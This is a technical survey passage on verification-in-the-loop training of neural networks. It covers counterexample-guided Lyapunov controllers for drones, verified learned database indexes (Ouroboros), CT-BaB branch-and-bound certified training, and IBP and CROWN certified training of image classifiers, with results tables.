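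Training with the exact gradient was much slower than training on stored counterexamples for the pendulum, but it was the only method that worked for the full drone. Dai and colleagues suspect that with the full drone's 12 state variables, training on stored counterexamples fits those states but causes large violations elsewhere. On the planar drone, the loss fluctuated widely with stored counterexamples and fell steadily with the exact gradient. This is some of the best evidence that an exact training signal can be worth the extra computing time, but it is limited. The averages for the full drone come from only three runs, and Dai and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

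They name the solver as the bottleneck but do not report how many programs they solved or how long each took. The times in the table are for fairly small regions. For larger ones, training took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar drone. They reached these regions by training on a small box and gradually enlarging it, starting each time with the networks from the previous box.

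In simulation with the real equations of motion, the planar drone's controller stabilised 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states, compared with 8,078 for a linear-quadratic regulator. The proofs, however, apply only to the network that imitates the physics. For the full drone, this network was fairly inaccurate because the solver could not have handled a larger one. In simulations with the real equations, V sometimes rose, although the drone always reached its target.

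### Searching with gradients and proving at the end

Simulating one step is enough to confirm a counterexample, so it is equally valid whether an exact solver or a quick search finds it. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, therefore searched for counterexamples with gradient steps and called a mixed-integer solver only when that search found nothing. Training continued until the solver found a proof. They describe a sound verifier inside the loop as a significant bottleneck, and report that dReal scaled poorly on their problems.

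Their solver also used the real equations of motion, enclosed between piecewise-linear bounds, rather than a network that approximates them. On path following, the method was about ten times as fast as earlier ones and gave a region of attraction about ten times as large. It was also the first automated method to produce provably stable controllers for balancing a pole on a cart and for a planar model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft.

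Wu and colleagues also dealt with the small region around the target that earlier methods had left out. They required V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at every step outside this region. Since V is positive outside the region, a system that starts with V = 5 and has ζ = 0.01 must enter it within 500 steps. They proved that the system then stays close to the target if the region is small enough and the controller's output at the target is nearly right.

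Gradient search runs well on graphics processors, which can follow gradients from thousands of states at once. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of SMT and mixed-integer solvers partly to the solvers' limited use of this hardware. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the training loop as a common scheme in control, but only some versions use an SMT solver to find counterexamples.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues also trained on counterexamples from gradient search and ran a formal verifier after training. This makes training fast but can make the final proof slow. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that verifying one of the drone controllers from Yang and colleagues took 8.9 hours. They explain that training on individual states removes violations but does not tighten the bounds a verifier must compute.

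### A database index with a guaranteed error

A database index maps each key to the location of its record. A learned index replaces the usual search tree with a network that predicts the record's position in a sorted table, and the database then searches near that position. Training data can cover every key in the table, but users may also look up keys that are not in the table. Without a proof, the prediction for such a key could be far off.

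*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes Ouroboros, a system that alternates training and verification until a network meets its specification. For its database index, the predicted position of any key between two neighbouring keys in the table must be at most 1,000 places below the lower key's position and at most 1,000 places above the upper key's. For instance, if neighbouring keys 70 and 90 are at positions 5,000 and 5,001, the network must predict a position between 4,000 and 6,001 for every key from 70 to 90.

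The index had two stages. A network with one input and 1,000 hidden neurons chose a second-stage network with 100 hidden neurons to predict the key's position. The table had 120,000 keys, so the specification had a very large number of parts, but they all concerned a single numeric input. With one input, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs has at most 1,001 linear pieces, which makes exact verification easy.

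When a prediction is too far off, the verifier returns the key, the system adds it to the training data with a correct position, and training resumes. For this index, the networks met the specification so easily that Ouroboros never used its methods for learning from counterexamples, and the verifier therefore served as a final check rather than a training signal. The first-stage network passed after a single round of training. The whole process took 47 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for training without verification.

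Another network trained with a solver in the loop had four inputs and 500 hidden neurons, and estimated how many rows a database query would return. The specification was that if one query asks for a subset of another's rows, its estimate must not be higher. The network failed its first check and passed its second, and the whole process took 43 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for ordinary training. On a test set made from counterexamples, an ordinary network was right 1.6 per cent of the time and the verified one 100 per cent, while accuracy on normal test data fell from 88.9 to 88.0 per cent. The first check took much longer than the second because a network that has not yet learned a specification is harder to verify.

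Ouroboros saves solver time in two ways. Each failed check returns several counterexamples, and the system samples more training points around them. Before the next check, it tests the network on old counterexamples and trains it further if it still fails on any of them. For a network with 13 inputs and 600 hidden neurons that predicts how long a program will need a block of memory, these measures cut the total time to 25 seconds, from 175 seconds with the plain loop that Pulina and Tacchella had introduced for neural networks more than a decade earlier.

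Wei and colleagues also compared training on counterexamples with training on a certified bound, using an index network with four layers of 128 neurons. The counterexample loop produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training on the bound had not produced one after 24 hours. The comparison may be unfair to certified training because their loss, as printed, penalises any distance between the bound and the permitted limit, even when the bound is already on the safe side.

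### The worst violation or any violation

Dai and colleagues' solver searched for the worst violation, while most verifiers stop at the first one they find. Boetius, Leue and Sutter studied whether this difference matters and whether the loop always ends in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023). Their loop repairs a trained network by finding the best-performing weights among those that satisfy the specification at every stored counterexample.

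They give a simple example in which accepting any violation can make the loop run forever. A model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. Each repair keeps θ as close to zero as the stored counterexamples allow. The correct answer is θ = 1, and if the solver returns the worst violation, x = 1, one repair is enough. But starting from θ = 0, a solver that stops early could return x = 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and continue towards 1/2. Each repair sets θ to the latest x, so θ never passes 1/2 and the loop never ends.

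| Model and allowed inputs | Solver returns | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded set with flat sides | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU neuron, box | Worst violation | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded set | Worst violation | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded set | Worst violation | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | Any violation | No |

For a linear model, the worst violation is always at a corner of the input set. There are finitely many corners, and once the loop has stored one, the repaired model satisfies the specification there, so the loop eventually stops finding violations. The same holds for a single ReLU neuron if the solver chooses a corner whenever several inputs tie. In a larger network, the worst input can be anywhere inside the set and can move after each repair, so this argument does not apply.

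The result removes the need for a loop when training linear models in a database index. Such a model has one input, so it can only break its specification at the two ends of each interval between keys. Boetius and colleagues wrote down the conditions for all these endpoints and solved for the best model directly. With an error limit of 100 places, 72 per cent of the models trained this way met the specification, compared with 58 and 30 per cent for two counterexample-guided methods that ran for at most five rounds.

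A small safety margin also prevents the endless sequence in their example. If each repair sets θ 0.01 higher than the latest counterexample requires, θ rises by more than 0.01 every time, and the loop ends within 100 rounds whichever violations the solver returns. The same reasoning applies to a network if training satisfies every stored counterexample by some margin m and the amount by which the network meets or misses the specification changes by at most L per unit of input. Every new counterexample must then be more than m/L away from all the old ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. With m/L = 0.1, a box of width 2 has room for roughly 400 of them with two inputs and about 4 × 10¹⁵ with 12. Real loops usually need far fewer rounds than this limit, but the limit shows why having few inputs helps so much.

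In practice, repair worked better when the verifier stopped at the first violation it found. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 34 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, all of which violated the same specification, with a three-hour limit for each repair. All 34 repairs succeeded when the verifier stopped early, compared with 28 when the same verifier searched for the worst violation. Using the worst violations usually reduced the number of rounds, but each took so long to find that the repair was slower overall. The repaired networks were about equally accurate in both modes, and no repair showed signs of running forever.

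Another method tested was to search with gradients first and call the verifier only when that failed. This was the fastest method in 70 per cent of repairs on an MNIST classifier, while searching for the worst violation was never the fastest. On the aircraft networks, however, gradient search generally found no counterexamples, although every network had some. A solver in the loop is therefore most useful where gradient search fails, and it is practical on the aircraft networks because they have only five inputs.

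### Small problems and few solver calls

Every controller and database network in these experiments had between 1 and 13 inputs. The networks were also small, but their possible size did not depend on the number of inputs alone. Ouroboros trained and verified a network with 13 inputs and 600 hidden neurons in 25 seconds, while Dai and colleagues needed almost three days for their full drone, which had 12 state variables, three networks to analyse together and only 80 neurons. In most cases the solver ran only after training had dealt with the existing samples, but Dai and colleagues' exact gradient required solving two programs for every weight update.

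The controllers' specifications also covered a whole region of inputs, whereas an image classifier needs more specifications as the number of images grows. Boetius and colleagues could repair their 784-input MNIST network because each repair covered only 25 images and pixel changes of up to 0.03. They chose this group size to keep the experiments feasible, and they say that such specifications have no practical relevance. The full training set would make 2,400 groups, and one network would have to satisfy the specifications for all of them at once.

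## A drone controller trained with branch and bound inside training

A counterexample-guided loop trains on single states, so it can produce a controller that is safe everywhere but slow to verify. Shi and colleagues developed CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound) to avoid this. It trains on boxes of states and keeps splitting them during training, much as a verifier would.

In the hardest test, a drone moves in a vertical plane and must hold a constant height. An observer network estimates the drone's state from laser measurements of distances to the ground, because the controller does not receive the true state. Four variables describe the true state (height, tilt, and how fast each is changing), and four more describe the errors in the estimates, so the specification covers eight dimensions. The networks are tiny, with one hidden layer of eight ReLUs each.

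### The specification

V is again the energy-like Lyapunov function that must fall at every step. The engineer chooses a box B of states around the target. The safe region is the part of B where V is below a threshold ρ, and the specification is:

for every state x in B, if V(x) < ρ, then V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and next x is in B

Here κ is a small positive constant, so V falls by at least a fixed percentage per step. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays in it and approaches the target.

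The condition V(x) < ρ comes from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024). Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B and then looked for a safe region inside it. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where V is |x|, the motor is too weak to bring the system back from beyond x = 2. If B runs from −3 to 3, no controller can make V fall everywhere in it, but setting ρ = 1.5 excludes the states from which the system can't recover. Yang and colleagues found that attacks on the drone could always find violations of the older requirement, so training on it could not succeed.

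Shi and colleagues turn the specification into a single number for each state:

g(x) = min( ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(next x) − (1 − κ)·V(x)) + distance by which next x lies outside B )

The specification holds exactly when g is zero or negative throughout B. The first term ensures that g is zero or negative for states outside the safe region.

### Why train on boxes

Suppose κ is 0.1 and the controller in the one-dimensional example has strength k = 0.9. For x between 0.8 and 1, the next state is 0.6x, well below the limit of 0.9x. No state in this box is a counterexample, so a counterexample-guided loop has nothing to correct.

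But a verifier that uses intervals cannot prove that the condition holds on the box. Without the controller, the next state would be at most 1.5, and the controller subtracts at least 0.72, so the next state is at most 0.78. It has to be below 0.9x, which may be as low as 0.72. The certified bound on the violation is therefore 0.06, and because this is positive, the verifier returns "unknown".

Splitting the box at 0.9 lets intervals prove both halves. Raising k to 1 also works, because it lowers the upper limit to 0.7 and so proves the whole box without splitting. Counterexample-guided training leaves all the splitting to the final verification and provides no incentive to raise k. CT-BaB uses both remedies during training. Its bounds are linear and usually tighter than these intervals, but they also become looser on larger boxes.

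The loss has three parts:

average over all boxes of [ ReLU(certified bound + ε) + λ·ReLU(violation at an attacked state + ε) ] + safe-region term

The certified bound is an upper limit on g over the box, and training uses its gradient to update the weights of the controller, the observer and V together. Once a box is proved with a small margin ε, it adds nothing to this part of the loss.

The second part uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to search each box for a real violation. Shi and colleagues include it to remove most counterexamples early, although its weight λ is only 0.0001.

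Without the third part, training could satisfy the specification by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere, which would shrink the safe region to nearly nothing. At each step, the method samples random states from B. If too few of them are in the safe region, it penalises the samples where V is too high. (The printed formula adds ρ where the description requires subtracting it.) Yang and colleagues' equivalent term needed carefully chosen states, which they selected with the help of a classical controller.

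### The algorithm

1. Divide B into a grid of boxes, about as many as one or two training batches. The drone starts with 44,032.
2. For each batch of 30,000 boxes, compute the loss and update the weights.
3. After each pass over the boxes, cut every unproved box in half. To choose the direction, try all eight dimensions and keep the cut whose two halves have the lowest total loss.
4. Continue for up to 15,000 steps. Splitting starts after the first 100.
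5. Load the final boxes into the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which splits them further until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time.

A weight update can make a proved box unprovable again, in which case the algorithm splits it later. The list of boxes grows during the drone controller's training, so one pass over it takes two steps at the start and about 680 at the end.

### One search spread over the whole run

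At each training step, CT-BaB computes only one bound for each box in the batch, rather than running the verifier until it reaches a verdict. Training the drone controller this way took 2.0 hours. Verifying the finished controller took 0.8 hours and 2.7 billion subproblems, even with the boxes from training, so doing this at each of the 15,000 training steps would take 500 days. The whole training run computed at most 450 million bounds for the batches and roughly 330 million more to choose the cuts, which is fewer than the single verification after it.

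The saving depends on reusing the boxes. Boxes that cover B still cover it after the weights change, so only the bounds need recomputing. A poor set of boxes loosens the bounds but leaves them valid, as poor guesses for the auxiliary numbers do in Dvijotham and colleagues' method.

Splitting also gives difficult regions more weight in training. The algorithm cuts them into more boxes, and every box counts equally in the average, whatever its size.

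### Results against counterexample-guided training

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with Yang and colleagues' counterexample-guided method on two drones, using the same network designs. One drone has a six-dimensional state, and its controller receives the true state, which is called state feedback.

| | State feedback, 6 dimensions | Laser sensor, 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes at the start | 46,336 | 44,032 |
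| Boxes at the end | 29.0 million | 20.4 million |
| Boxes proved without further splitting | 95.6% | 94.0% |
| Subproblems in the final verification | 154 million | 2.7 billion |
| Verification time with the exported boxes | 49 seconds | 0.8 hours |
| Verification time without them | 144 seconds | timed out at 12 hours |
| Verification time, Yang and colleagues | 1.1 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Volume of the safe region, relative to theirs | 16 times | 164 times |

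On the six-dimensional drone, most of the speed-up comes from training. Even without the exported boxes, verification is about 27 times as fast as for Yang and colleagues' controller, and loading the boxes speeds it up by another factor of three. On the eight-dimensional drone, verification finished only with the exported boxes.

The safe regions differ much less in width than in volume. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and in six dimensions, a region with 16 times the volume is about 1.6 times as wide. The regions also fill little of their boxes B, about 1 per cent for the first drone and 0.1 per cent for the second, although the target in the safe-region term is 10 per cent.

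CT-BaB's controllers were faster to verify on all five systems with published training times, but three of them took longer to train, and the total is not always lower:

| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues: training + verification | CT-BaB: training + verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 12.4 min + 39 s | 3.3 min + 3.0 s |
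| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 7.3 min + 94 s | 11.8 min + 5.3 s |
| Drone, state feedback | 6 | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.5 h + 49 s |
| Drone, laser sensor | 8 | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h |

The state-feedback drone takes 1.51 hours in total with CT-BaB and 1.24 hours with the counterexample method. CT-BaB is also slower on the four-dimensional pendulum. It saves the most time on the eight-dimensional drone, taking 2.8 hours instead of 9.0, because verification takes up nearly all the time there. An engineer verifying several versions of a controller would also benefit from faster verification, but only if the versions can share a training run.

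CT-BaB also produced a verified controller for the planar vertical-takeoff aircraft. Training took an hour and verification took 16 seconds. Wu and colleagues had reported a verified controller for this aircraft in 2023, but Yang and colleagues found that its verification had missed parts of the region, and the training no longer worked once they fixed this.

A later comparison was less favorable to CT-BaB. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran each method with five random seeds. On the state-feedback drone, CT-BaB's safe region was about 19 times as large as that of Yang and colleagues, close to the original result. But CT-BaB succeeded in only four of five runs, while the older method succeeded in all five. For this drone, the comparison tested success with attacks, not proofs. On the task of balancing a pole on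 a cart, CT-BaB succeeded in one of five runs.

The 2025 paper also proposes a counterexample-guided method, which first uses simulated trajectories to find a large region and then removes violations. For the drone, this region was about 150,000 times as large as CT-BaB's, but nobody has proved that the drone reaches its target from all of it. The verifier proved only that the drone can never leave a certain part of the region, and that proof took 58 hours. Verification is harder for this method because it treats time as continuous, so the verifier has to bound the slope of V as well as its value.

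In their 2026 tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues present CT-BaB as a way to avoid two weaknesses of counterexample-guided training, which needs a specially prepared starting point and may produce a model that is hard to verify. They report that certified training made a drone model 5 times faster to verify, whereas the table shows an 80-fold difference. They do not give details of their comparison, so the two figures may come from different models or settings.

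### How exact the signal is

For each box, the true worst violation lies between the violation the attack finds and the certified bound. This gap narrows as the boxes shrink, so enough splitting would bring the signal arbitrarily close to exact. If every bound reached zero or below, the boxes would also form a complete proof, and no separate verification would be needed.

When the drone controller's training ended, 6 per cent of the boxes, or about 1.2 million, were still unproved. The final verification examined 2.7 billion subproblems, an average of about 2,200 for each unproved box. Training therefore relied on loose bounds for the hardest parts of the region until the end. The exact result came only once, after training, and did not affect the weights. Shi and colleagues suggest using it only if verification fails, in which case training would continue. So CT-BaB is certified training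 with bounds that tighten during the run, and its training signal is not exact.

Box splitting also has difficulty at the target, where V is zero and cannot fall. Any looseness in the bounds there looks like a violation, however small the box. Yang and colleagues changed the verifier to favour cuts through the target, which helps because V often has a kink there. To allow for loose bounds, a sample program in the 2026 tutorial accepts violations of up to one millionth.

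*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a related method that does end with a proof. It trains a barrier certificate, a function that proves a system can never enter an unsafe state. The training loss covers whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid once training converges, with no separate check. Training took only a few epochs on most of the test systems, while FOSSIL, an older tool, often needed many rounds of training and verification.

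### Why boxes multiply with dimension

Halving every side of a box gives 4 smaller boxes in two dimensions, 256 in eight and 4,096 in twelve. For images with 784 pixels, it would give about 10²³⁶.

The two-dimensional pendulum starts with a grid of 58,080 boxes, about 240 along each side of B. The eight-dimensional drone starts with nearly as many, but that is fewer than four along each side. By the end of training, the drone's number of boxes has grown 464-fold, enough to halve every side of each box once but not twice.

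The algorithm does better than this by cutting only the unproved boxes, each in the most useful direction. The tutorial describes a faster rule for choosing the direction, which multiplies the slope of the linear bound in each dimension by the box's width in that dimension and cuts where the product is largest. Such rules help when a few variables cause most of the looseness, but given the hardness results for the number of inputs, they cannot remove the exponential growth in the worst case.

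Shi and colleagues say their work is limited to low-dimensional systems, and later papers have not removed this limitation. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certified bounds for systems with random disturbances, but reports guarantees only up to five dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up branch and bound by limiting how fast the slopes of V can change, but the computation it needs still grows rapidly with dimension. The 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues includes a drone with twelve state variables, but the evidence for the drone's safe region is a simulation of over a million trajectories, and longer attacks still found violations.

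### Splitting on neurons

A verifier can instead split on the unstable neurons. The number of cases then does not depend directly on the number of inputs, so verifiers for image classifiers usually work this way. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on internal neurons during training as a way to handle higher dimensions.

Neuron splitting alone would not be enough for the drones in CT-BaB. The state-feedback controller has eight hidden ReLUs, which allow at most 256 on-off patterns, but CT-BaB used 29 million boxes, so the ReLUs cannot be the main difficulty. The drone's motion involves sines, cosines and products, and V is quadratic, so the problem stays nonlinear even after every ReLU is fixed as on or off. Smaller boxes tighten the bounds on the ReLUs, the motion and V at once. Neuron splitting is more useful for larger networks and simpler physics.

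Verifiers can also split the ranges of sines, products and other nonlinear operations inside the calculation. The tutorial lists this as a feature of alpha-beta-CROWN and notes that this splitting can give complete verification without dividing the input box.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine both kinds of splitting in a verifier called CLIPPER. It encloses the physics between linear bounds. At each stage, it can either divide the range of a state variable, which tightens those bounds, or fix the sign of a neuron in the controller. They point out that a neuron split may not tighten the linear bounds by itself, because ordinary bound propagation ignores the condition that the split adds. Current verifiers include that condition by adding multipliers and adjusting them to get the best bound. CLIPPER checks finished controllers over many time steps, and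 nobody has yet used it for training.

Two papers from November 2026 combine regions and neuron cases inside a counterexample-guided loop. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) divide the states into cells and solve a mixed-integer program for each one. Three of their designs for V are positive away from the target by construction, so the solver only has to check that V falls. They tested the method on a pendulum and a vehicle following a path.

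*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the ReLUs of V to define the regions. Its program lists every region on which V is linear, even when V has several hidden layers. It can check that V is positive on a region by testing only the region's corners. The slope of V is constant within each region, so the only nonlinear part of the other condition is the physics, which the program handles by branch and bound within the region. In an example with two state variables and eight neurons, the program found 16 regions and returned counterexamples from the ten that violated a condition.

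Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program lists regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools, and that it proved the stability of systems that current verifiers could not handle. Its results apply to the real equations of motion, whereas Dai and colleagues' proofs covered a network that imitates them. However, the loop trains only V, with the controller already fixed, and the number of regions can still grow rapidly with the number of state variables.

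## Image classifiers trained on bounds and verified exactly afterwards

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so training can't divide the set of allowed images into boxes as CT-BaB does for drones. Researchers instead train image classifiers on quick bounds and run an exact verifier only after training.

Exact verification usually fails on networks trained only against attacks. In an example from De Palma, a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD attacks classified 88 per cent of test images correctly. It still classified 73 per cent correctly when AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, could change each pixel by up to 2/255. But a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could prove the network robust to such changes on only 1.2 per cent of the first 500 test images. A network of the same design trained partly on bounds classified 82 per cent of test images correctly,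 and the verifier proved it robust on 64 per cent of the same 500 images.

### Interval bounds for one layer

Most of this work uses IBP, the interval method from the two-ReLU example. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, write it in terms of the centre and radius of each interval. Suppose input i of a layer lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Its centre is cᵢ = (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 and its radius is rᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2. A neuron computes z = w·x + b. Moving input i away from its centre by at most rᵢ changes z by at most |wᵢ|·rᵢ, so

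w·c + b − |w|·r ≤ z ≤ w·c + b + |w|·r

where |w| is the list of absolute weights. For example, let z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4. The centre of z is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 and its radius is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so z lies between −0.2 and 3. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends, which gives an output between 0 and 3.

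Both steps are exact for a single neuron. The error comes from chaining layers, as in the two-ReLU network.

IBP multiplies by two matrices per layer, W for the centres and |W| for the radii, where an ordinary forward pass multiplies by one. It therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, regardless of how many neurons are unstable. A seven-step PGD attack needs seven forward and seven backward passes.

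To get a loss, IBP bounds each margin, the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score. If mⱼ is the lower bound on the margin over wrong label j, the certified loss is

ln(1 + sum over j of e^(−mⱼ))

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed with the worst margins instead of the actual ones. Because the loss rises whenever a margin falls, it is at least as large as the true worst-case loss.

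IBP bounds start out extremely loose. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, its radius is ten times that of its inputs, and this growth repeats at every layer. Training therefore starts with ε at zero and raises it gradually. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) recounts that the original method needed hundreds of epochs for this, and that Shi and others shortened it in 2021 with better starting weights and a penalty on exploding bounds.

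### Tighter bounds in early certified training

In 2018, Wong and Kolter used the triangle relaxation, which turns the search for the worst input into a linear program. Solving that program for every image would be slow, so they used its dual, a companion problem in which every feasible point gives a valid bound. A single backward pass through the network finds a good feasible point. Dvijotham and colleagues' learned verifier, also from 2018, predicts a point in a similar dual problem.

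CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals to bound the hidden neurons and CROWN's tighter linear bounds only for the output. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, explain that this makes the computation grow linearly with the number of layers rather than quadratically. The original CROWN-IBP moved from these bounds to plain IBP during training.

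### Mixing attacks with bounds

Networks trained on IBP alone are easy to verify but not very accurate. The most successful recent methods combine an attack with a bound. MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

(1 − α) · loss at the attacked image + α · loss from the IBP bound

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP training. De Palma set α to 0.5 for changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but to only 0.004 for changes of 2/255. Even a weight this small can matter, because the IBP loss may be very large. If the loss is 0.8 on the attacked image and the IBP loss is 50, the combined loss is about 1.0, and a fifth of it comes from the IBP loss.

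SABR instead applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image. De Palma used a box with sides 1 per cent as long as the full set's for changes of 2/255, and 70 per cent as long for 8/255. The box leaves out most of the allowed images, but the intervals inside it are much tighter. A third method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins from the attack and the bound before computing the loss.

None of these losses is a certified bound, because each may be above or below the true worst-case loss. Training therefore no longer provides a guarantee, and an exact verifier has to supply the proof afterwards.

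Exact verification adds more when the allowed changes to an image are small. Kaulen and colleagues report results for two published MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10. For changes of up to 2/255, linear bounds alone proved 51.4 per cent of test images robust, and exact verification raised this to 63.2 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, it raised the figure only from 34.6 to 35.4 per cent. Training for the larger changes relies so heavily on the bound that it leaves few images for branch and bound to settle.

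Training on bounds can also make networks more robust to attacks. De Palma and colleagues found that pure IBP training outperformed training against ten-step PGD attacks for large perturbations on CIFAR-10, although the networks were shallower and the training was longer.

### The paradox of tighter relaxations

Training on a tighter bound often produces a worse network, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks on five different bounds and verified each network with the bound it had trained on. They measured a bound's tightness with a score that summarises how many images it can prove robust on an ordinary network as the allowed change grows.

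| Bound | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Can jump | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | yes | yes |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound. hBox handles linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs, so it is provably tighter than IBP on every network.

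Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training finds the best possible weights for each bound, a strictly tighter bound certifies at least as many images as a looser one. On the weights that are best for IBP, hBox certifies every image that IBP does, so the best weights for hBox must certify at least as many. Since hBox did worse, gradient descent must have failed to find good weights for it. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the bounds, shown in the last two columns.

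Some bounds are discontinuous, so a tiny change in the weights can make them jump. Consider the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and an adjustable weight w. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with either zero or the ReLU's input, whichever fits better. For w between −1 and 0, it uses zero, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w passes 0, it switches to the ReLU's input, and the bound drops from 1 to w, although the true minimum is still 1. At w = 0.01, training that follows the slope of the bound would raise w, even though lowering w to just below 0 would lift the bound from 0.01 to 1.

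The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move along a line, IBP bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) from the triangle relaxation. Because u and l depend on the weights, the resulting bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can multiply at every layer. Jovanović and colleagues derive a formula that allows a degree of up to 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

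The most direct evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment that deliberately loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. Other versions widened the intervals by varying amounts, never more than the fixed amount, which made their bounds tighter but introduced jumps. With a widening of 1.5, the fixed version certified 77.3 per cent of MNIST images. A version with few jumps certified 79.6 per cent, and one with very many certified 11.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. Tighter bounds therefore helped until the jumps became too frequent.

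It is harder to say how much of the original comparison each property explains. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified relaxations, but fixing one property usually made another worse, and none of the modified bounds outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Smoothing the loss should help if jumps and local optima are the problem. Balauca and colleagues replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They prove that this average has no jumps and that its local optima are less sharp.

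The average has to be estimated by sampling. One of their methods, PGPE, adds random noise to the weights and subtracts the same noise, compares the two losses, and repeats this for many directions. It used 256 sampled sets of weights and needs only the value of the loss, not its gradient. These are the shares of test images that an exact verifier proved robust for a small network:

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
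|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, ordinary gradient | 91.2% | 77.2% | 37.7% | 25.7% |
| CROWN, ordinary gradient | 90.0% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 23.0% |
| IBP, smoothed | 87.0% | 74.0% | 34.1% | 21.8% |
| CROWN, smoothed | 91.5% | 74.3% | 39.0% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, CROWN beat IBP in every column, which supports the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues. But for the larger changes, ordinary IBP training was the best of the four. The rows with and without smoothing are not fully comparable, since PGPE started from networks that had already been trained against attacks.

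A second method, RGS, averages the gradients at two noisy copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters and changes of 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 59.3 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 56.4 per cent for MTL-IBP, and its standard accuracy was also higher. The gradients on either side of a jump contain no information about its height, so RGS does not fully correct for jumps, and its success may have other causes as well.

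The paradox also seems weaker when the allowed changes are small. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large ones in their main experiments. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues found that CROWN without smoothing reached 53.2 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 45.4 per cent for IBP. After careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP reached 60.9 per cent at 2/255, while no IBP network exceeded 56.0 per cent. CROWN-IBP did best at 2/255 when it kept a large share of its tighter bounds until the end of training, but at 8/255 it did best when it switched almost entirely to IBP.

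### What the paradox implies for an exact signal

Would an exact signal, which has no relaxation error, be even harder to optimise than CROWN? These experiments tested only relaxations, but part of the answer follows from simple mathematics.

The exact worst-case loss changes continuously with the weights. If a small weight change alters the loss at every allowed input by at most 0.01, it also alters the largest of those losses by at most 0.01. But the input that produces the largest loss can change abruptly. In the earlier network with output a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), if b = 1 and a falls from 1.001 to 0.999, the worst input moves from 1 to −1 while the worst-case loss barely changes. The gradient then acts on b instead of a, and training may alternate between adjusting the two. This is a milder problem than the one with CROWN, whose bound can get much worse after a tiny weight update.

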